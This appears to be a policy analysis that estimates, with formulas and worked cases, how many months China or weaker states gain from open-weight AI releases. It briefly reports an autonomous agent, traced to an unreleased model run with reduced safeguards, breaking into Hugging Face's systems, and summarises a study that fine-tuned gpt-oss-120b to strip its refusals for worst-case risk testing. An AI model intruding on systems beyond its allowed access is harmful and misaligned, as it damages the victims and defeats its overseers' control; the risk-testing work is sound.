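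Nobody has measured how long defenders take to turn access to a model into working protection. In July 2026, the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house that passes flaws found with AI to government and critical-infrastructure defenders. Commey notes that the announcement gave no figures for how quickly anyone fixed the flaws.

A window before release, if it works, makes the weights less valuable to the rival because some vulnerabilities will have been fixed and the rival will be closer to having its own model. If the rival would predictably have had its own model in seven months, getting the weights after six would gain it only one month.

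### Evidence for a smaller effect

Many more flaws are being discovered, but attacks have not increased comparably. The technology site Clubic reported that more than 100,000 flaws had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025. The security company VulnCheck found that the share attackers exploited stayed near 1.4%.

This is weaker evidence than it first appears. If the share stayed the same while the total more than doubled, the number of exploited flaws also more than doubled, from under 700 to about 1,400. The count also leaves out exploitation that no one noticed, and skilled spies try to avoid detection. Still, the evidence is a good reason not to assume that hackers will use every flaw a model finds.

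British officials have also looked for a rise in attacks. In September, Martin wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Martin reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) that in early November experts still saw no matching increase in exploitation, although the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month.

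The NCSC's warning later that month about AI-assisted attacks does not necessarily contradict this. Attackers may be using AI for work they used to do by hand, or the rise may have begun too recently to appear in the earlier assessments. Martin reports that, according to the NCSC, the attackers exploited no new weaknesses and their tools gave them no capability that a typical attacker lacked. AI made them faster and more persistent, and lowered their costs.

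If most successful attacks are on organisations that have neglected basic precautions, a state does not need the best model to carry them out. Kimi K3 can sometimes get through a weakly defended network unaided, and skilled people have done so for decades. Against such organisations, an American release would mainly let Chinese hackers attack more targets with fewer failures. It would add a new capability mainly against well-defended targets, such as defence companies and government networks, which an intelligence service is most likely to care about.

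China also has its own means of finding flaws. According to a guest commentary published by RUSI, a British defence think tank, the Chinese company 360 Digital Security Group has reported significant progress with a system it developed itself. The company's report does not show that the system matches the best American models.

A state with competent hackers but weak AI laboratories could gain more, because it already has people who can direct the model and check its work. ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK* reports that the NCSC expected in 2025 that only highly capable states would have the resources to build their own offensive AI models, while other attackers would use off-the-shelf models. But a state with weak laboratories can already download the best Chinese open model, so an American release would add only its advantage over that model.

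### What defenders gain from open models

In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into parts of the hosting site Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI later traced the intrusion mainly to one of its own unreleased research models, which it had been testing with reduced safeguards. To analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, Hugging Face's staff first tried leading models through commercial services. Commey recounts that the services refused to process the data because it contained real attack material.

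Hugging Face then finished the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open Chinese model that it ran on its own computers. This also kept the sensitive records away from outside companies. Hugging Face recommended that commercial services keep their safeguards and that defenders keep a tested model of their own for work those services reject.

The case shows that open weights can help a defender in an emergency, but it is weak evidence for publishing the most capable models. GLM 5.2 was good enough for the job even though it was several months behind the best closed models on cyber tests. Nobody compared it with a closed model on the same records, and Commey notes that the services' refusal rate is unknown. Commey also suggests that providers could offer an emergency mode to responders whose identity they have checked. This would meet the same need without a public release, unless the provider withdrew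 the model, as Anthropic did with two of its models in June 2026.

According to Martin's September report, NCSC official Dave Chismon argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. If he is right, attackers will gain first when both sides download a model on the same day. Giving defenders earlier access is therefore worth more than one would expect for a model that is equally useful to both sides.

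An openly released American model could also help China defend its networks, even if Chinese hackers never used it. The country's software makers could use the model to find and fix flaws in their own products, including flaws that American intelligence services may be exploiting.

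## Judging how long the advantage lasts and whether months matter

Once China has its own equivalent of a released model, the lasting value of the download depends on what China did with it in the meantime.

### Benefits that fade, are banked or compound

A benefit fades if it ends when the rival gets its own equivalent model. For example, a ministry that uses the released model to translate documents faster from January to July gains nothing more from it in August, because by then it would have had an equally good Chinese model anyway. In the earlier notation, A(t) − B(t) falls to zero at month L.

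A rival banks a benefit if it keeps what it gained from the release even once it has its own model. A banked benefit is worth most when the opportunity to gain it is about to close. Suppose a downloaded model lets an intelligence service steal ten extra documents a month for seven months, and each document stays useful for two years. If the targets repair their systems before China has its own model, the service could not have stolen those 70 documents later, so the release adds 70 × 24, or 1,680, document-months of use. If the service could have stolen the same documents seven months later, the release adds only seven months of use for each, or 490 document-months.

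Most of the advantage of getting a weapon into service seven months early fades, because the army would have had it soon anyway. But its crews keep the extra practice, and its engineers can start on the next version sooner. If a war breaks out in those seven months, the early weapon could matter a great deal.

A benefit compounds if it produces further benefits, so that the gap between A(t) and B(t) keeps widening after month L. The main candidate is AI research, where a laboratory could use the released model to build a better one, then use that one to build another that is better still.

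### What a few months mean when progress is fast

A lag in months does not show how much better the leader's models are. Rearranging the earlier formula for lags in task length gives the difference, where d is the doubling time in months:

ratio of task lengths = 2^(L/d)

METR (2026) found that the length of tasks AI models can complete doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the doubling time at 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

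| Lag | Ratio if task length doubles every 7 months | Ratio if it doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 7 months | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 10.1 |

A seven-month lag now means a nearly fourfold difference in task length, up from twofold. For a forward-looking lag, the calculation should strictly use the rival's own doubling time. Mozilla's estimate of 3.9 months for open models gives a ratio of 3.5.

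The ratio shrinks as the rival's own models improve. If a downloaded model handles tasks 3.9 times as long as the rival's best model can on the day of release, the ratio falls to 2.2 after three months, and the advantage is gone after seven. Fast progress therefore makes a release more valuable at first but obsolete sooner. A year after release, frontier models would handle tasks ten times as long as the released model can.

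Whether the ratio matters depends on how long the job is. If China's best model succeeds half the time on eight-hour tasks, a model seven months ahead does so on 31-hour tasks. That difference could decide whether the model is useful for a job that would take a skilled person two working days, but both models are probably good enough for a job that takes half an hour.

The doubling time is fairly certain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, which would keep the seven-month ratio between about 3.4 and 4.5. The task lengths are much less certain, because a consistent error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

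The value of a fourfold ratio is harder to judge. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI models. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The measure also consists largely of software tasks whose answers a computer can check. Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress on other work may not have sped up as much. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability and that its staff judged none of the designs useful. An analyst can use the ratio for programming and some kinds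 of hacking, but should not assume that a seven-month lead makes a model four times as good at strategy or intelligence analysis.

### Whether a released model speeds up the rival's research

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence that AI can accelerate AI research. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

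Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI help accounted for about 80% of the acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it.

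Outsiders cannot fully check the conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it removed information that could speed up other developers. If so, Anthropic's research is fast partly because of its methods, which a rival would not get by downloading the weights.

Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its Claude models wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers research more broadly. According to a Chinese news report on these measurements, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude "led" about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.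 "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised. Claude did none of the measured work entirely on its own.

These figures do not translate directly into research speed. Claude models made the ratings behind the 26%, so an error they share would affect the whole measure. Volume of code is an even weaker guide. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and every project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. A commenter on a post by Kwa points out that on those assumptions even instant coding could at most double a laboratory's output of code. A 45-fold increase must mean that engineers now write far more code for each result, and much of that code may add little.

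METR's estimate is more useful for valuing a release. If AI help accounts for 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9, AI help alone would bring research to about 1.7 times the earlier pace. Chinese laboratories already get some help from their own models, however. Let r be the speed of research with the released model and b the speed with the rival's own best model on the day of release, both relative to research at the earlier pace. If b rises steadily until it equals r after L months, then roughly:

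months gained = L × (r − b) ÷ (2 × r)

The table uses L = 7 and r = 1.7. The values of b are illustrative because nobody has published a measurement of b for a Chinese laboratory.

| Help from the rival's own models | b | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.4 months |
| Moderate | 1.4 | 0.6 months |
| Nearly as much as the released model gives | 1.6 | 0.2 months |

By this estimate, using a released model to do research puts a Chinese laboratory about one to six weeks ahead of where it would otherwise be. This is in addition to the one to three months it gains from using the weights as a training base, though the two gains may overlap if the laboratory's chips limit both.

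The lower half of the range is more realistic, partly because China already has models that are good at some research work. scaling01 notes that Kimi K3 matched Claude Fable 5 at writing kernels, the low-level programs that make AI chips run efficiently. Better kernels let researchers run more experiments on the same chips.

A rival also needs many chips to match Anthropic's speed-up, because research automation depends on running many copies of a model and testing their ideas. The earlier estimate was that 100,000 agents running Kimi K3 would need about 50,000 Huawei chips. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough guess that AI companies run their models with 10,000 times as much computing power as the public does. If the same weights help a laboratory less when it has fewer chips, r would be below 1.7 in China.

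### Does the gain compound?

Suppose a release has put a Chinese laboratory three weeks ahead of its baseline, and from then on its pace depends only on how good its own models are. It will go through the same stages as it would have without the release, each three weeks earlier. A year later, it will still be three weeks ahead, even if research keeps accelerating, because the baseline accelerates in the same way.

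A three-week lead represents a larger gain in capability as progress speeds up. If the length of the tasks models can manage doubles every 3.6 months, a laboratory three weeks ahead of its baseline has models that manage tasks 14% longer. If the doubling time falls to 1.8 months, the same lead makes those tasks 30% longer. The benefit compounds in that sense, but one release does not itself cause progress to accelerate.

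The three-week lead may also shrink because of a shortage of chips. Faster research doesn't bring new chips sooner, since their arrival depends on factory schedules and smuggling, so a laboratory that reaches a stage early has fewer chips at that stage than it would have had later. To renew the advantage, American developers would have to keep publishing better models, so that the rival always had a better research assistant than it could build itself.

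The leader also continues to use newer models. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's acceleration is clear only when the data include models the company had not released. In April 2026, Epoch AI judged the gains from automated research to be noticeable at most, but expected them to grow within a few years. Companies with more chips could then run more of the best automated researchers and pull further ahead, even if their advantage in chips stayed the same. An open release would offset part of that added lead.

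This reasoning would be wrong if downloading a single model could get a laboratory past a barrier that would otherwise have stopped it for years. Evidence of that would be a lasting change in a laboratory's rate of progress after it adopts a much stronger model from elsewhere. A brief jump in its scores would suggest only that it had caught up. Researchers could use Chinese laboratories' scores on Epoch AI's scale to distinguish the two, but they would have to compare those laboratories' progress with that of laboratories that did not adopt the model.

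### The case that a short lead can be decisive

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argues that once AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, a company could run a vast number of them and make a decade of progress in algorithms in a year or less. The resulting systems would be much more capable and would develop new weapons. He compares this with the Gulf War of 1991, when a coalition perhaps twenty or thirty years ahead of Iraq in military technology destroyed a large army with few losses of its own.

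The argument depends on how fast research becomes. If research made a decade of progress each year, a seven-month lead would equal almost six years of progress at today's pace. At the twofold speed METR estimated for Anthropic, it would equal fourteen months at the old pace. To turn seven months into a twenty-year lead, a state would need research to run more than thirty times as fast as normal. The speed-up would also have to extend to weapons, which need factories and field tests as well as ideas.

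Aschenbrenner's argument would be weaker if research stopped speeding up as AI took over more of the work, for instance because laboratories ran out of chips for experiments. That has not happened yet, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. There is much less evidence that better AI leads to better weapons. If states with access to the best models still take as long as others to design, test and build weapons, a lead in AI will be worth less to their armed forces than Aschenbrenner expects.

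*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors, applies the idea to a case very close to an open release. Chinese spies steal the weights of an American company's best model in early 2027 and use them to speed up Chinese research. The theft keeps China close behind, but the American company stays ahead because it has more chips and soon has newer models. When the Americans later find signs that their newest system is not trustworthy, they are reluctant to stop because China is only about two months behind.

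A published model could narrow the lead as a stolen one would, without the risk of a failed theft. The scenario would look less plausible if Chinese laboratories gained frontier weights and their research hardly sped up, or if automated research reached a limit in 2027. Events so far have not counted against its timetable, and Mowshowitz judges from METR's findings that the real acceleration is several months ahead of it.

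Amodei of Anthropic argues both for slowing down and for keeping the American lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI is helping to build the next generation of models. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects a complete pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

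On this view, a lead is valuable because an American company that is seven months ahead can spend several of those months on safety and still finish first. If a release brings China two months closer, the company has two fewer months for safety work. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the lead is too short for this anyway. Lifland writes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, so the United States probably needs an agreement with China. If Lifland is right, two months either way make little difference to safety, though they might affect how willing each side is to negotiate.

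In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but objects that the danger of a Chinese lead is "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a marginal advantage in models becomes military domination, and why manufacturing, energy, engineers and alliances should matter so little by comparison. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh all of these.

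Amodei's position would be stronger if he explained how a better model would lead to lasting control. It would be weaker if states repeatedly led in AI for six months or a year, used their best models freely, and gained nothing that their rivals could not soon match. The United States has had roughly such a lead over China for several years without gaining a decisive military advantage. But this is limited evidence against Amodei's position, because he is worried about systems more powerful than any that existed in those years.

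### The case that adoption matters more

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding draws a different conclusion from history in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that industrial revolutions changed the balance of power through technologies that spread across whole economies, and that countries gained more from spreading them widely than from leading in a new industry. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States became the stronger industrial power. It had more ordinary mechanical engineers, who spread machine tools and new production methods through many industries. A century later, Japan led in parts of electronics but was slower to adopt computers across its economy, and it did not overtake the United States.

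These changes took decades, so a seven-month lead in models would make little difference. China would gain from the release of an American model to the extent that the lack of such a model was holding Chinese firms back. For most everyday uses, that lack isn't holding them back, because they can already download Kimi or DeepSeek. The release would not fix a shortage of chips to run the models or of people who know how to use them.

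Ding's theory rests on a few historical cases. It concerns economic power over long periods, so it doesn't rule out a large advantage for a small group of hackers who get a better model first. The theory would be seriously weakened if a country with poor general skills gained a lasting economic lead because a few of its companies had the best AI, or if AI systems could install and supervise themselves, so that firms no longer needed many trained engineers to adopt them.

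*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, explains why adoption is slow. New methods may appear quickly, but companies must then build useful products, people must learn to use them, and organisations must change how they work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign their buildings and production lines around electric motors. In dangerous work, such as medicine or weapons, testing and regulation slow adoption further. The PLA's trouble with poor data and inadequate tests fits this account.

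If Anthropic's own figures are right, however, an organisation can change very quickly, because the share of its research that Claude led rose from under 1% to 26% in six months. But Anthropic makes the tool, employs experts in it and does almost all of its work on computers. An army or a steelworks would find it much harder to change. Narayanan and Kapoor would have more reason to reconsider if hospitals, ministries and armed forces came to depend on AI for routine work within a year or two of first trying it.

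Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* supports the emphasis on adoption with recent Chinese examples. China leads in drones and battery chemistry, and its companies are ahead at turning inventions into products even in some fields where American laboratories still lead in research. A state that is good at this may get more from a second-best model than its rival gets from the best. China may therefore be able to exploit an American release faster than Americans expect.

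### Weighing a small chance of a large effect

Ding, Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right about most of the economy and much of the armed forces. Aschenbrenner and Amodei are concerned with a narrower event, AI taking over most AI research, which needs few adopters and could happen inside one company. An analyst can accept the slow view for ordinary uses and still give some weight to the fast one.

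Even if a short lead can be decisive, a release changes the outcome only if it cuts the lead below the length needed. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead and a release cuts its lead to five. The release makes a difference only if the lead needed is between five and seven months. If three months is enough, the United States still has a decisive lead, and if a year is needed, it never had one.

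Nobody knows how long a lead must be to be decisive. If an analyst considers every length from zero to 24 months equally likely, the chance that the required lead falls in that two-month range is about 8%. If the analyst also puts the chance that a lead in AI can be decisive at all at 30%, the chance that this release changes the outcome is about 2.5%. Both inputs are guesses, and people who disagree about releases may differ by a factor of ten on each. A 2.5% chance of deciding which state dominates the other would still outweigh everything the release saved on translation and programming, so the estimate for a release near the frontier depends heavily on a probability that nobody can yet measure. For an older model that shortens China's wait by only a few days, the same calculation gives roughly a one in a thousand chance.

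## Worked estimates for five releases

One formula can combine the earlier steps for any release and any rival:

months gained = w × (L − s)

As before, L is the wait until the rival would have had an equally good model anyway, and s is any extra time it needs to adapt the released one. The new term, w, is the share of the rival's intended uses for which the released model is better than anything it already has and it has enough chips to run the model. A result of two months can therefore mean improving all of those intended uses two months early, or half of them four months early. If s is longer than L, the gain is zero.

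Release dates, test scores and model sizes are measurements, but every value of w and most values of s are assumptions. Each low figure combines the inputs that make the release least valuable, and each high figure those that make it most valuable, so the true value probably lies well inside the range. The time laboratories save on their next models is again a separate figure.

### Llama 2 to China, July 2023

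The largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, was the first open model to approach the frontier, according to the research company SemiAnalysis. Chinese developers could already use the first Llama, which Meta had licensed only for research, or early domestic models such as ChatGLM. Llama 2 was probably better than these at nearly everything, so w is 1.

By the earlier estimate, China matched Llama 2 after four months with 01.AI's Yi-34B. L is therefore four months if 01.AI's test results are fair and the company would have kept to the same schedule without Llama 2. If studying Llama 2 saved its engineers two months, L was six months. If another Chinese company privately had an equally good model before Yi, L was shorter, so the low estimate uses three months.

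Researchers had taken about two months to adapt the first Llama to Chinese text. People who worked in English or wrote code did not need this adaptation, so the central estimate sets s at one month. The gain is then 1 × (4 − 1), or three months. The result depends most on the date of the Chinese equivalent, since raising L from three months to six increases the gain from two months to five.

For the laboratories, if Llama 2 supplied a quarter of the computing power behind a company's next model, and the company's effective computing power was growing fourfold a year, that model would arrive 2.5 months sooner. If Llama 2 supplied half, the calculated gain would be six months, but the actual gain cannot exceed the four-month wait for Yi.

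Hardware hardly limited the use of Llama 2's 70-billion-parameter version. At 16 bits per parameter, the model takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on two 80-gigabyte chips. Its known military uses were experiments. For everyday work, the advantage it gave ended when Yi was released, although engineers kept whatever skills they had learned on Llama 2.

### gpt-oss-120b to China, August 2025

OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and a smaller version on 5 August 2025. China probably had better general models already. On Epoch AI's index, gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8, compared with 142.2 for DeepSeek R1-0528 and 145.8 for a Qwen3 model that Alibaba had published eleven days earlier. The margins of error overlap, so the ranking is uncertain, but China clearly already had models of about this standard.

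The baseline changed quickly during OpenAI's safety tests. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI at first compared the model mainly with R1-0528, but Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out partway through the work. After adding them to the comparison, OpenAI concluded that its release would not significantly advance what open models could do on tests relevant to biological weapons.

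Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, trained gpt-oss-120b further to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They imagined an attacker with skilled engineers and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. That describes a state with weak laboratories better than it describes China. The extra training removed nearly all of the model's refusals. On a set of outside biology tests, the retrained model scored about three to five points higher than R1-0528 with a web browser. This probably overstates the difference, because R1-0528 did not receive the same extra training.

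The model's main advantage was its small size. It runs on one 80-gigabyte chip, whereas the Qwen3 model's 235 billion parameters take up about 118 gigabytes even at 4 bits each. By 25 February 2026, Alibaba had a model with only 35 billion parameters that scores 144.9 on Epoch AI's index, so L was at most 6.7 months for uses that depend on size, such as equipment in the field. China has enough chips for most other purposes, so the central estimate sets w at 5%. The gain is 0.05 × 6.7, or 0.3 months, and it disappears once the smaller Alibaba model is available. The result depends mostly on w. If a quarter of Chinese uses depended on size, the gain would be 1.7 months.

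Laboratories could also use the model as a teacher model. *OpenResearcher* (2026) used gpt-oss-120b to generate examples of long research sessions, although higher-scoring open models were available. Chinese laboratories had good teacher models of their own, so the release probably saved them only days or weeks.

Two days after publishing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI released GPT-5 as a closed model. If OpenAI had published GPT-5's weights instead, China might have gained most of the 8.4 months that passed before Kimi K2.6 overtook that model on Epoch AI's index.

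### Ergo to China, December 2026

Amazon released Ergo on 1 December 2026 under its own open-weight licence. Customers can download the weights from Hugging Face and adapt them with their own data (Millward, 2026, *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*). China's best substitute that day was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot had published four weeks earlier. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes it as a further-trained version of Kimi K3 with 3 trillion parameters.

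Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337 and Ergo 323 on the index that Raschka used. Kimi is also ahead on eight of the twelve tests in Amazon's comparison. The table shows six of the twelve, with the closed model Claude Fable 5.2 for reference.

| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Ergo | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 77.9 | 74.2 | 75.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | 63.3 | 46.2 | 65.2 |
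| Terminal-Bench Science | 35.7 | 21.3 | 70.2 |
| FrontierML (machine learning) | 29.6 | 24.5 | 53.5 |
| AI SWE (Amazon's own engineering tasks) | 58.6 | 65.4 | 78.7 |
| Ultra Long Horizon (Amazon's own long tasks) | 13.1 | 20.5 | 72.6 |

Three of the four tests that Ergo wins are Amazon's own. Amazon kept the data for these tasks out of training, which makes them fairer than many public tests, but its engineers may still have designed Ergo with similar work in mind. The central estimate assumes that Ergo improves a quarter of Chinese uses.

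Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and K3.1 Pro on 23 October, 99 days apart. At that pace, its next version would arrive at the end of January, two months after Ergo, and may well be better at everything. Adapting Ergo could take one of those two months. It works with the standard programs for running open models, but Amazon optimised it for its own chips, and Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes TechCrunch as doubting how easily others could run it at first. The gain is therefore 0.25 × (2 − 1) months, or about a week. This estimate depends most on the length of the wait. If Moonshot took four months to catch up, the gain would be about three weeks.

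Once adapted, Ergo would need less hardware. Its 1.1 trillion parameters take up 0.55 terabytes at 4 bits each, compared with 1.5 terabytes for K3.1 Pro. The weights would therefore fit on four of Nvidia's H200 chips instead of eleven, though conversations would need some extra memory. Amazon reports that Ergo took 14.3 minutes on average on Amazon's own engineering tasks, compared with 21.7 for Kimi. A ministry with few chips might therefore choose Ergo, even though it is the weaker model overall.

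The two models may also be more useful together. Kimi solves 58.6% of Amazon's engineering tasks and Ergo solves 65.4%. If their failures were independent, at least one of them would solve 86% (1 − 0.414 × 0.346), about as many as the closed Claude Opus 5.5 solves alone. The real figure is lower because the models often fail on the same tasks. The user also has to work out which answer is right, which is easiest when a computer can check the result, as it often can for code or a software exploit.

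Chinese laboratories would gain days or a few weeks from Ergo as a training base, since they can already use K3.1 Pro.

### The strongest public closed model to China, December 2026

Claude Fable 5.2 led the public models on 3 December, with 368 on Raschka's index. If Anthropic had published the model's weights that week, China's best substitute would again have been Kimi K3.1 Pro. Of the twelve tests in Amazon's comparison, Kimi is ahead of Fable 5.2 on two and within about three points on another two. These four cover fairly routine coding and office work. Fable 5.2 is clearly ahead on the other eight, which suggests setting w at two-thirds.

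GPT-5 is a measured precedent for the wait, since a Chinese model took 8.4 months to pass it. Fable 5.2 had already been on sale for about a month, so the central estimate uses seven months for L. Two sources suggest that the wait could be longer:

- *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones.
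- Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models tend to be more robust and more useful than open ones with similar scores.

But DeepSeek took only 4.3 months to match o1-preview on several tests, and *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds that the backward-looking lag has varied from 2.2 to 9.8 months on the Artificial Analysis index. The estimates therefore use 5 to 12 months for L.

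Security checks and the move to Chinese chips might take a month, which would make the gain 2/3 × (7 − 1), or four months. The gain again depends most on L, rising from 2.7 months to 7.3 as L goes from 5 months to 12. Chinese laboratories would also finish their next models one to three months sooner, according to the earlier estimate.

Anthropic has not published the model's size. If it is similar to Kimi K3's, China has enough chips to run the model for hackers and analysts, but not for every research project that could use it. Some Chinese companies already buy access to Claude through resellers. The low estimate allows for both by reducing w to a half.

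China would gain most in weapons research, long investigations and hacking. For hacking alone, GPT-6.2 Astra's weights might be worth more than Fable 5.2's, because Astra succeeded on AISI's hardest network. Most of the advantage would be gone by the summer of 2027, but Chinese agencies would keep any documents they had stolen, and Chinese laboratories would keep any better models they had built.

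The date of publication can change the estimate greatly. According to Raschka, K3.1 Pro was level with Claude Fable 5.1 on the day K3.1 Pro's weights came out. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that it ranked slightly above Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra on another Artificial Analysis index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5. Publishing Fable 5.1's weights on 4 November would therefore have added little to China's everyday work. Fable 5.2 widened the gap again within weeks.

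### Kimi K3 to the United States, July 2026

American users who were content with a hosted service already had Claude Fable 5, a better model, so Kimi K3 gave them no new general ability. Kimi K3 was useful mainly to people who needed the weights, for example to keep data on their own computers. Their alternatives were older Chinese open models, such as GLM-5.2, and weaker American ones.

Raschka's dates give an upper limit on how long the United States took to produce an equally good open model. Kimi K3 matched the level closed models had reached in April, and Ergo matched their June level. Ergo is therefore ahead of Kimi K3 on that index, and it arrived four and a half months after Moonshot announced K3. GLM-5.3, from another Chinese company, might have met the need sooner, since it was available by mid-September. The central estimate uses three months for L. It sets s at zero because vLLM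 could run Kimi K3 on American chips as soon as the weights were released.

If a tenth of American uses needed open weights of this quality, the gain was 0.1 × 3, or 0.3 months. That tenth is a guess, and it affects the result more than anything else. At 30%, the gain would be 0.9 months.

A figure in months leaves out the money saved. Fortune (2026) reported in July that fear of runaway bills was forcing companies to reconsider how they used the most powerful models. Uber had spent its entire AI budget for 2026 in four months. Open models can cut such bills, although users still pay for the computing power. Hardware was no obstacle to running them, because American companies own most of the world's AI chips.

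The leading American laboratories did not need a weaker model as a starting point, but they could study the two new architectural designs that Moonshot disclosed. A smaller company that used Kimi K3 the way Cursor used Kimi K2.5 might have finished its own model up to 2.5 months sooner. American agencies could also gather useful intelligence by examining a rival's best public model on their own computers. That intelligence became less useful in October, when Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro.

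### The five results

Results are in months. Bold inputs come from release dates or published experience. The other inputs are assumptions, some of them informed by test scores.

| Release | Low | Central | High | Input that matters most | Effect on laboratories' next models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 to China | 1 × (3 − **2**) = 1 | 1 × (**4** − 1) = 3 | 1 × (6 − 0) = 6 | L | 1–4 months sooner |
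| gpt-oss-120b to China | 0 | 0.05 × **6.7** = 0.3 | 0.25 × **6.7** = 1.7 | w | Days or weeks sooner |
| Ergo to China | 0 | 0.25 × (2 − 1) = 0.3 | 0.33 × (4 − 0) = 1.3 | L | Days or weeks sooner |
| Claude Fable 5.2 to China (hypothetical) | 0.5 × (5 − 2) = 1.5 | 0.67 × (7 − 1) = 4 | 1 × (12 − 0) = 12 | L | 1–3 months sooner |
| Kimi K3 to the United States | 0 | 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 | 0.3 × **4.5** = 1.4 | w | Little for the leaders, up to 2.5 months for smaller companies |

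The differences between the cases are more reliable than the figures. On the central estimate, gpt-oss-120b, Ergo and Kimi K3 each gave the rival about ten days or less, because the rival already had something as good for most purposes. w would have to be badly wrong to bring any of them close to the central estimate for Fable 5.2.

### The same releases and a state without frontier laboratories

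Suppose a state such as North Korea or Iran would need five years to train its own equivalent of a leading model. It could get one sooner by downloading a Chinese model. It would need about as long to install and adapt a Chinese model as an American one, so that time, s, drops out of the calculation.

When OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b, this state could already download the Qwen3, Kimi and DeepSeek models that China had. But it would have fewer chips than China, so a model that runs on a single chip would be useful to it more often. If running on a single chip mattered in a quarter of its uses, the gain was 0.25 × 6.7 months, or about 1.7 months, which is five times the central figure for China.

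For Fable 5.2, the state would wait for a Chinese company to build and publish an equivalent. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights 12 days after offering the model as a service, and at that pace the state would get an equivalent almost as soon as China did. The main uncertainty is whether Chinese companies will keep publishing their models. Interconnects expects them to run into funding difficulties before American companies do, possibly before the end of 2026. But it also argues that if one country banned strong open models, another would eventually train and release them, because training a model near the frontier costs little compared with deploying it at scale.

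The central estimate assumes a 90% chance that someone else publishes an equivalent, after an average of 7 months. Otherwise the state would have to steal a model or train its own, which would take 28 months on average by the earlier calculation. The expected wait is therefore 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 28, or 9.1 months. If the state had enough chips and engineers for only a third of its intended uses, the gain would be 9.1 ÷ 3, or about three months.

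| Release | China: low, central, high | State without frontier laboratories: low, central, high |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 0, 0.3, 1.7 | 0, 1.7, 3.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (hypothetical) | 1.5, 4, 12 | 0.8, 3, 19 |

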